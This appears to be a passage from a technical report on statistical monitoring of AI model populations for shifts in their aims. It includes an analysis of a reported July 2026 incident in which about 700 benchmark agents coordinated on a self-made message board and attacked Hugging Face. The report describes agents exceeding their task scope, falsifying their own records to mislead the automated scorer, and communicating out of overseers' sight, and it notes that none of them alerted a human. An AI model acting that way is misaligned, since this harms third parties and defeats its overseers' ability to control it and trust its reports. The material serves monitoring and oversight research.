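Some users were affected more than others because the routing was "sticky": a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. If 16% of conversations stayed on a faulty server in the example above, two answers from the same conversation would both fail 3.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% if every request were routed independently. A monitor that groups answers by conversation could use this difference to detect a fault that affects only some conversations.

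### From an alarm to a claim about aims

A fault like this one could show up on the variance chart, because instances on faulty servers would score differently from the rest. They would appear to have different aims even though their weights and memories were the same. To check, the observer can move the unusual instances to other servers and repeat the questions. If the difference disappears, it came from the servers.

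If only the mean has shifted, the observer can first have the current judge rescore stored answers from the baseline period. If those scores change, the judge has changed. If the old weights are still available, the observer can then run them on the current servers. A low score would point to the hardware or software, while a normal score would suggest that the cause is the new weights or what the instances have since read and remembered.

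Endpoint monitoring can help separate these last two causes. An alarm on an endpoint at about the time of the shift would suggest an update to the weights or the serving software. Without an alarm, memory or conversation becomes a more plausible cause. Monitoring cannot detect a change in aims that comes only from these, because its requests contain only the letter "x" and none of an instance's notes or history.

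## About 1,200 agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but some began exchanging messages, and many of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A monitor compares a population with its own past, but no one had measured a baseline for these agents before the attack.

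OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to records of the incident for six days. Two work at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and one works at Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

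### What a share of 58% describes

Seven hundred out of 1,200 is about 58%. As a description of what happened on the board, this figure has almost no sampling error, because the records cover nearly all the agents there. As a measure of how willing the agents were to attack, it depends heavily on which agents belong in the denominator:

| Agents counted | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All agents on the message board, about 1,200 | about 700 | 58% |
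| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, 533 | more than 480 | over 90% |
| All agents launched, at least 20,000 | about 700 | at most 3.5% |

The last row is a rough bound because the published figure is only "tens of thousands". It also understates how willing the agents were, since those that never found the board didn't face the same choice.

The first two rows differ because many agents on the board had little opportunity to join. If 90 to 100% of the 533 took part, only about 170 to 220 of the other 670 did, or 25 to 33%. Some had finished their runs before the attack began. Others were still running when a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. The 500 or so agents that did not take part therefore cannot all be counted as refusals. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent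 that refused outright.

### A disposition that all the agents shared

Every agent may have had the same tendency to join, with chance deciding which ones did. It is also possible that 58% would always join and the rest never would. Each agent ran only once, so the total is consistent with both explanations.

Agents repeatedly started communicating without copying one another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs were already leaving each other messages in May. OpenAI erased the messages on 6 July, but within a day of the next runs starting, agents had set up a new message board. A few hours later, an agent that did not know about this board set up another, which most agents came to use. Two agents also separately introduced personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. The first mailbox never received a message, but other agents adopted the format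 of the second.

These recurrences are good evidence of a shared tendency to communicate, but they are not independent replicates. Most of the agents were instances of a research model that was trained while the earlier boards existed, so it may have learned to look for a board. OpenAI had also trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A shared tendency to communicate does not establish a shared tendency to attack another company.

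Participation among agents on the board climbed from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one agent announced a technical advance and another confirmed it. Chance acting separately on each agent cannot explain why hundreds joined so close together, so their decisions must have had a common cause. If joining counts as 1 and not joining as 0, the variance between agents rose from 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8) to 0.25 when half had joined, then fell to about 0.09. An observer who checked only at the midpoint would have seen an even split and missed the move toward near-unanimity.

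### Differences between the two models

The 1,196 transcripts that matched a search for the board came from two models. The internal research model produced 1,074 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, produced 122. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on Sol. These figures imply very different participation rates:

- research model: 0.95 × 700 = 665 of 1,074, or 62%
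- GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.05 × 700 = 35 of 122, or 29%

If the agents had acted independently, the gap would be about seven standard errors. But a fair comparison would match agents by task, budget and time of arrival, which cannot be done from the totals. Agents from one model may have had more time on the board during the attack. The 5% figure is also rounded.

Even if the gap is real, the choice of model explains only about 4% of the variation in which agents took part. The variance between the two models is 0.90 × 0.10 × (0.62 − 0.29)², or about 0.01, and the total variance is 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.24. The rest of the variation is among agents that ran on the same model.

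### Differences between tasks

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the task requires. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, and the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had such tasks. Task differences therefore probably strongly affected which agents reached the board.

Task type could have had less effect on whether agents joined the attack, because at most 53 of the 533 agents already on the board stayed out. Suppose that a fifth of the 533, or 107, had solvable tasks. Even if all the agents that stayed out came from this group, at least half of the group would still have joined. Wijk and colleagues do not give the actual split by task type, which would settle how much the task mattered at this stage.

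### Influence of agents on one another

The surge on 11 July followed a message from another agent, so communication mattered. Agents may have learned from the message about an opportunity that each would have taken alone, or seeing others join may have persuaded them.

If agents respond separately to the same news, the joining rate is proportional to 1 − *J*, where *J* is the share of agents that have already joined, so the rate is highest at the start. If they follow each other's example, the rate is proportional to *J*(1 − *J*), which peaks when half have joined. Participation began to climb steeply at about 06:00 UTC, and joining peaked between about 08:00 and 09:00. The delay before the peak fits imitation, but it would also occur if agents checked the board at different times.

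The agents' written reasoning offers some further evidence. A model tagged the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, with as many tags per agent as applied:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about, or access to, the program that would score their task | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
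| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these agents seem to have still wanted a passing score and to have seen the attack as a new way to get it. This supports shared news over persuasion as the explanation for why they joined. However, all 100 had joined, so the table cannot show how they differed from agents that did not. If 97% of the non-participants also wanted information about the scorer, that motive would not explain why some agents joined and others didn't. Wijk and colleagues also did not have time to check the tags carefully.

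Other records show agents changing each other's priorities. One agent with a very large remaining budget objected that a risky experiment would forfeit its chance of passing, then agreed after others urged it on. It believed it had probably lost that chance already. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent, which gives a 95% interval of about 15 to 49% for the whole board. This work covered many projects besides the attack.

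Several explanations can apply to the same agent. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but went ahead, with the words "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### How agents that held back reasoned

The agent that refused outright concluded that another agent was probably behind some malicious uploads, and that it should avoid the activity. A different agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but continued with the rest of the attack. A third vetoed a proposal to email a researcher to ask for access to data, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person). The agent that had proposed the email complied, so agents could restrain each other as well as encourage each other.

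Many agents that joined the attack also noted that it was out of scope, so recognising the problem did not reliably separate them from the agents that held back. Only three to six agents in the whole dataset considered alerting a human, and none tried to. Nobody knows whether the agent that refused would refuse again from the same starting point. Its refusal might reflect a lasting difference, something particular in its context, or chance.

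### Why 1,200 agents may count as 20

Suppose an observer wants to use the 58% to predict what would happen if OpenAI ran the same evaluation again. The agents shared messages and depended on the same few discoveries, so their decisions were correlated. Nobody has measured this correlation. With an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect introduced earlier is

1 + 1,199 × 0.05 = 60.95

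and the 1,200 agents carry as much information as 1,200/60.95, or about 20, independent ones.

| Assumed correlation | Equivalent independent agents | Approximate 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 56 to 61% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 48 to 68% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 37 to 80% |

Adding more agents would barely help, because at a correlation of 0.05, even 10,000 agents on the same board would give only as much information as just under 20 independent ones. The true correlation could well be higher, because the agents changed course so suddenly. One agent made both of the early discoveries that led to the attack. If it had failed and no other agent had succeeded in its place, the share might have been close to zero.

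The missing correlation describes how much the share would vary from one run to another, so estimating it requires replicate populations, not just the one in this incident.

### Selected transcripts and falsified records

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A participation rate calculated from this sample would be far too high, because the search selected for agents that took part. The later set of 1,196 transcripts came from a search for contact with the message board. It is suitable for studying agents on the board, but it has no comparison group because it contains no agents that stayed off the board.

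To check how complete the records were, the investigators had a model trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to their authors. It linked 99 to an agent in the dataset (95% interval: about 94.6% to nearly 100%). Because the check sampled messages, it provides little evidence about agents that read the board but wrote nothing. Many transcripts also lack some activity, and a few end too early, so an agent that joined the attack in a missing stretch would look like a non-participant.

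Some agents falsified parts of their own records, apparently to mislead the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and all the cases they saw were small, obvious tests. Even if all of these transcripts were misclassified, the participation share would still be between about 50% and 66%. That range doesn't account for undetected falsifications, and the search missed at least one.

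Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to classify them, even though instances of Sol had joined the attack. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its early analyses missed a large amount of data. A mistake that the classifier repeats in every transcript does not average out over 1,200 agents. If Sol was more lenient toward agents running on Sol, part of the gap between 62% and 29% would come from the classifier. Human readers could test for this by labelling a random sample of transcripts from each model.

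### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result if researchers repeat the tasks in a simulated network where the agents can do no harm:

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared disposition and chance | restore each agent to the moment before its decision and continue the run several times | the same agent joins in some continuations and not in others |
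| Different models | give both models the same tasks, budgets and messages | one model joins more often |
| Different tasks | assign solvable and impossible tasks at random | agents with impossible tasks join more often |
| Influence between agents | run the same tasks with agents kept apart | far fewer agents attempt an attack |

Two continuations per agent would be enough for the first comparison, just as two draws per instance were enough to tell apart the two earlier populations with the same failure rate.

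Isolated agents can't learn from others' discoveries or follow their example, so a low attack rate might only mean that agents couldn't manage an attack alone. Researchers could separate these effects by giving some isolated agents the key discovery, others the discovery plus messages from agents that had joined, and a third group neither. Suppose that 10% attempted an attack with neither, 60% with the discovery alone and 90% with both. The discovery would then account for 50 percentage points and the example of others for a further 30.

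The most important model to test, the research model, is unavailable. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it. Researchers could run the comparisons on Sol, but only about 5% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on Sol.

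## A worked sampling plan for four kinds of change

In the July incident, each agent ran only once and nobody had measured a baseline. An observer who plans ahead can calculate how many instances, prompts and repeated answers it takes to tell one kind of change from another. The following example is fictional, and its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose that aim scores run from 0 to 100 and that the population mean is 60. The variance is 25 between instances, 25 for the instance-by-prompt interaction and 400 for draws. The copies' true scores therefore have a standard deviation of 5 points, while repeated answers from one copy to one prompt have a standard deviation of 20. In each of two periods, every instance in the sample answers the same 10 prompts 4 times. The noise in an instance's average has a variance of

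25/10 + 400/40 = 12.5

so the averages that the observer sees have a variance of 25 + 12.5 = 37.5. Between the two periods, one of four things happens:

- A: every instance drops by 3 points.
- B: a fifth of the instances drop by 15 points and the rest stay put.
- C: half the instances rise by 6 points and the other half drop by 6.
- D: no instance's aim changes, but the draw variance rises from 400 to 1,840.

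B adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 15² = 36 to the between-instance variance, and C adds 6² = 36, both by the identity for a mean and variance derived earlier. D raises the noise to 25/10 + 1,840/40 = 48.5, also an increase of 36.

| Change | Shift in mean | Observed variance of instance averages | Draw variance | Between-instance variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.5 | 400 | 25 |
| A | −3 | 37.5 | 400 | 25 |
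| B | −3 | 73.5 | 400 | 61 |
| C | 0 | 73.5 | 400 | 61 |
| D | 0 | 73.5 | 1,840 | 25 |

D is an extreme case, with a mean of 60 and a variance of 1,840. Scores between 0 and 100 with that mean cannot have a variance above 60 × 40 = 2,400, so many of D's answers must lie near the ends of the scale.

### Which measurements separate the changes

An observer who tracks only the mean cannot tell A from B, because the mean falls by 3 points in both. The variance of the instance averages differs between A and B, but it is the same in B, C and D. The mean separates B from C and D. C and D match on both measures, so the observer has to tell them apart by how much each instance's own answers vary.

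The mean squares described earlier make this comparison. In both C and D, MS(instance) is 40 × 73.5 = 2,940. MS(interaction) is 400 + 4 × 25 = 500 in C and 1,840 + 4 × 25 = 1,940 in D. Subtracting and dividing by 40 gives the between-instance variance:

- C: (2,940 − 500)/40 = 61
- D: (2,940 − 1,940)/40 = 25

If each instance gave only one answer, neither subtraction would be possible. One answer from each instance to each of the 10 prompts would be enough to tell C from D, because the variance around the instance and prompt averages would be 425 in C and 1,865 in D. But it would not show what caused the increase. The 1,865 could be 25 from the interaction and 1,840 from draws, as in D, or 1,465 from the interaction and 400 from draws, which would mean the instances had developed strong and lasting differences on particular topics. Only repeated answers to the same prompt can separate the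 interaction from the draws.

With 10 prompts and 4 draws per prompt, each instance contributes 30 independent differences, so one instance per period would usually be enough to detect the rise in draw variance from 400 to 1,840. Detecting a change in the mean or in the between-instance variance takes far more instances.

### Instances needed to detect a shift in the mean

Suppose that the observer draws *n* fresh instances at random in each period. The difference between the two means has variance (V₁ + V₂)/n, where V₁ and V₂ are the observed variances of the instance averages before and after. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the shift must equal 2.8 standard errors, as before. Squaring and rearranging gives

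n = 7.85 × (V₁ + V₂)/shift²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding. For change A, this is 7.85 × (37.5 + 37.5)/3² = 65.4, so the observer needs about 66 instances per period.

The *power twomeans* page in the manual for Stata, a statistics program, gives the same formula as the starting point for a more exact calculation. In its example, detecting a difference of 0.3 litres in lung capacity takes 176 people per group when the standard deviation is 1 litre. The formula above gives 175. The more exact calculation adds one person per group because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the data.

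B has the same mean shift as A but needs more instances because the variance also rises. The required number is 7.85 × (37.5 + 73.5)/9 ≈ 97 per period. Sampling plans often don't account for this. For example, PNNL's *Design 2 Sample T Test*, a guide from a US government laboratory, warns that its plan assumes roughly equal variances in the two populations.

### Instances needed to detect a change in spread

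If the instance averages are normally distributed with variance V, the sample variance from *n* instances has a standard error of V × √(2/(n − 1)). The error is proportional to V, so it is convenient to work with logarithms. The logarithm of the sample variance has a variance of about 2/(n − 1), whatever V is, and the difference between two periods has a variance of about 4/(n − 1). Setting this difference equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

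n = 1 + 4 × 7.85/[log(V₂/V₁)]²

For B and C, V₂/V₁ is 73.5/37.5 = 1.96, and its natural logarithm is 0.673. The formula gives 70.3, or about 71 instances per period. Stata's *power twovariances* uses the F distribution, which is the exact distribution of the ratio of two sample variances, but this makes only a small difference. In an example comparing the weights of potato chip bags, the exact method requires 97 bags per plant and the approximation requires 96.

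Rounded up, the requirements are:

| What the observer wants to detect | Instances per period |
|---|---|
| Shift in the mean in A | 66 |
| Shift in the mean in B | 97 |
| Rise in observed variance from 37.5 to 73.5 (B, C or D) | 71 |
| Doubling of between-instance variance from 25 to 50 | 122 |

B is therefore easier to detect from the variance than from the mean. The doubling in the last row is harder to detect than B or C. Noise makes up a third of the observed variance, so the observed variance rises only from 37.5 to 62.5, a ratio of 1.67.

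These numbers assume a single test. To test both the mean and the variance without raising more false alarms, the observer can test each at the 2.5% level, which increases the first requirement from 66 to 80 and the third from 71 to 85.

With 71 instances, the variance test would also report a change in D 80% of the time, even though no aim has changed. Once the observer subtracts each period's noise, the estimated rise in between-instance variance would be about 36 in C (95% margin ±27) and about 0 in D (±28).

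### Following the same instances

With fresh instances, part of the difference between two periods comes from which copies happened to be in each sample. Measuring the same copies twice removes this source of error if their differences are stable. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the copies' true scores in the two periods. The change in one copy's average then has variance

2 × 25 × (1 − ρ) + 2 × 12.5

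and the number of tracked instances needed is 7.85 times this variance divided by the squared shift:

| Correlation of true scores | Variance of one copy's change | Instances needed to detect a 3-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfectly stable differences) | 25 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 44 |
| 0 | 75 | 66 |

In the best case, the plan needs 22 copies measured twice, compared with 132 different copies for the fresh samples. If each copy's unusual reactions to particular prompts are stable too, the interaction noise also cancels and 18 copies are enough. With so few copies, a t-test needs about two more. Pairing questions helps for the same reason. Kaplan cites 2025 work by Wang in which comparing two models question by question was up to several times more powerful than comparing their averages.

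Tracking also makes unequal movement easier to detect. In C, the movement raises the variance of the changes from 25 to 61. If the observer knows the noise level well, about 21 tracked copies are enough to detect this increase, compared with 71 fresh ones per period. But the variance of the changes is also 61 in D, where 12.5 comes from the first period's noise and 48.5 from the second's, so the observer still needs repeated answers to tell C from D.

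A shift in the mean is harder to detect when copies change by different amounts. B has the same mean shift as A, but detecting it takes 54 tracked copies because the variance of the changes is again 61.

Copies may also disappear between measurements. If those that drifted furthest are more likely to finish early or be shut down, the remaining copies will look more stable than the full group was. An observer can check for this by comparing the first scores of the copies that dropped out with those of the rest, though this would not reveal drift that began after the first measurement. Measuring some fresh instances in the second period is another check.

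### Whether instances or answers are scarcer

With one draw per prompt instead of four, the noise is 25/10 + 400/10 = 42.5 and the observed variance is 67.5. More instances are then needed, but fewer answers in total:

| Prompts × draws per instance | Instances per period, 3-point shift | Total answers | Instances per period, doubled between-instance variance | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
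| 10 × 1 | 118 | 1,180 | 318 | 3,180 |
| 10 × 4 | 66 | 2,640 | 122 | 4,880 |
| 20 × 2 | 64 | 2,560 | 116 | 4,640 |
| 40 × 1 | 63 | 2,520 | 113 | 4,520 |
| 10 × 16 | 53 | 8,480 | 87 | 13,920 |

If instances are plentiful and each answer costs money, one draw per prompt is cheaper. If instances are scarce, extra draws reduce the number needed, but detecting the shift would still take 44 fresh instances per period even if the observer knew each one's true score exactly, because the instances themselves differ. Tracking the same instances across periods removes this limit if the differences between them are perfectly stable. With 16 draws per prompt, about 9 tracked instances would then be enough according to the formula, or about 11 with a t-test.

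The best number of answers per instance depends on relative cost. Suppose that obtaining one instance costs as much as *K* answers, and that each instance gives *m* answers, each to a different prompt. The number of instances required is proportional to 25 + 425/m, and the cost of each is K + m. The total cost is therefore proportional to

(25 + 425/m) × (K + m) = 25K + 425 + 25m + 425K/m

Only the last two terms depend on *m*. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at *m* = √(17K). The best *m* is about 13 if an instance costs as much as 10 answers, and about 41 if it costs as much as 100.

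In practice, instances are usually the scarcer resource. An operator can easily start new copies of a model, but they have no memories of their own and hardly differ from one another. Copies that have worked for months cannot be produced on demand. A company with only 40 such copies cannot supply a different set of 66 each period, but it can follow all 40 from one period to the next.

In the table, adding prompts works better than adding repetitions when the number of answers is fixed. Messing found the same on the MMLU exam. Using a fixed budget for more questions, and then for several wordings, halved the estimation error compared with the standard single-wording approach. Repeating each question three times used two thirds of the budget with almost no benefit. Messing wanted a precise average score, but an observer who also needs to separate draw noise from prompt-specific quirks can use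 twenty prompts with two draws each. This requires slightly fewer instances than ten prompts with four draws each.

### When the figures stop being reliable

The calculation for the variance depends heavily on the scores being normally distributed. AnalystSoft's *Two-Sample F-Test for Variances*, a software help page, describes the test as very sensitive to departures from normality. Extreme scores have a large effect on a sample variance. The logarithm of a sample variance has a variance of about (kurtosis − 1)/n, where kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. With a kurtosis of 6, the observer would need 2.5 times as many instances as with normal scores. An observer who used the normal formula would raise a false alarm more than 20% of the time instead of 5%.

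Changes B and C do not cause this problem by themselves, since they produce distributions with kurtosis of about 3.1 and 2.5. For heavy-tailed scores, the observer can calculate the interval by resampling whole instances, or use the Brown-Forsythe test, which compares distances from the median. Heavy tails affect the test for the mean much less, because the average of 66 scores is close to normal unless a few scores are extreme.

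The formula fails more seriously for rare behaviours. Suppose that 1% of instances turn completely against the aim and drop from 60 to 0. This adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 60² = 35.6 to the variance, almost exactly as much as C does. The formula therefore gives a sample of about 71 instances per period, but a sample of that size has a 49% chance (0.99⁷¹) of containing none of the affected instances, in which case no test can detect the change. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the observer needs 299 instances. An instance that scored 0 would stand out without a variance test, because it would be nearly 10 standard deviations below the rest.

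Scores near the end of the scale also give little information about how copies differ. Stanford AIMS Lab describes this problem in benchmarks that the strongest models have nearly mastered, where a test can be reliable overall but unable to separate the top models. If nearly all copies fully support an aim on every prompt, the observer needs prompts hard enough that some answers go the other way.

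Variance estimates from one situation may also mislead in another. In Messing's safety test, where 94% of responses counted as safe, judges' disagreement about particular items accounted for about twice as large a share of the variance on the log-odds scale as on the probability scale. He warns that the expected gains from a design do not carry over to tests with different base rates. An observer who expects a rare behaviour to become common should recalculate the plan at several rates.

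Using new prompts in each period can make a small shift undetectable. The plan above leaves out the variance between prompts because the prompts stay the same. Suppose this variance is 100 and the observer chooses 10 new prompts for the second period. The difference between the two sets then adds 2 × 100/10 = 20 to the variance of the estimated shift. That alone gives a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the smallest detectable shift would be 12.5 points even with unlimited instances. Detecting a shift of 3 points would take at least 175 prompts per period.

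If the observer keeps the same prompts for years, copies may come to recognise them. The observer can replace a few prompts at a time and ask both the old and the new ones during one period. Any difference between the answers to the two sets in that period comes from the prompts rather than from a change over time.

Communication between instances breaks the assumption of independence, which matters most when the observer wants to know why a population moved. Suppose that an observer compares populations exposed to some influence with matched populations that were not, and that talking gives the instances within each population a correlation of 0.05. With *n* instances, the variance of a population's mean is

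37.5 × [0.05 + 0.95/n]

For 66 instances, this is 2.4, and for an unlimited number it is still 1.9. Detecting a 3-point effect takes about six populations of 66 instances in each condition (396 instances), or about eight populations of 20 (160 instances). Adding populations therefore requires fewer instances than enlarging each population.

Models can also share errors without communicating. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with human experts' ratings, and combining the models by unanimous vote or by benchmark performance made the ratings correspond even less well to how much pupils learned. Rating lessons is an unusually noisy task, so AI judges may do better on aim scores. But an observer who uses several judges cannot assume that their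 errors will average out.

### The procedure in order

Each step below depends on the ones before it. The figures assume the original plan of 10 prompts and 4 draws.

1. **Null test.** Measure the unchanged population twice, on different days and servers if possible. With 30 tracked instances, the two means should differ by less than 1.8 points 95% of the time. If they differ by much more, look for the cause before going on. A change of servers alone can move scores by about as much as the shift in A, as it did in Kaplan's tests.

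2. **Components.** Estimate the variance components from the null test and recalculate the sample sizes. A pilot of 30 instances gives only a rough answer. If the observed variance is 37.5, its 95% interval runs from about 24 to 68, so detecting the 3-point shift could take anywhere from 42 to 119 fresh instances per period. For usable estimates of the components in a benchmark, Messing recommends at least 30 items, three wordings and five repetitions.

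3. **Mean.** After the suspected change, measure the same instances again with the same prompts, settings and judge. Estimate the average change and calculate its interval by resampling instances. A clear shift is consistent with A or B.

4. **Spread.** Subtract each period's own noise, then compare the between-instance variances. If only the raw variance has risen, the copies have become noisier, as in D. If the mean has shifted and the corrected variance has not changed detectably, report how large a rise the data could have missed, because a small sample could make B look like A.

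5. **Groups.** If the corrected variance has risen, look for groups among the copies' changes as well as their scores. In C, the two groups end up 12 points apart, or 1.96 standard deviations of the observed scores, which is just too close to produce two peaks. Changes are easier to separate because each copy's starting position cancels. With 16 draws per prompt in both periods, the groups' average changes are 3.8 standard deviations apart.

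6. **Re-measurement.** Test the same instances again later, adding new prompts to see whether the groups differ more generally. For the original prompts, use one of the two null-test measurements as the baseline for forming the groups and the other for checking them. If both comparisons used the same baseline, they would share its noise, and even identical copies that had not moved would fall on the same side of the average about two thirds of the time. With separate baselines, that figure is 50% for identical copies and about 80% for the groups in C. Around 20 instances are enough to tell these apart.
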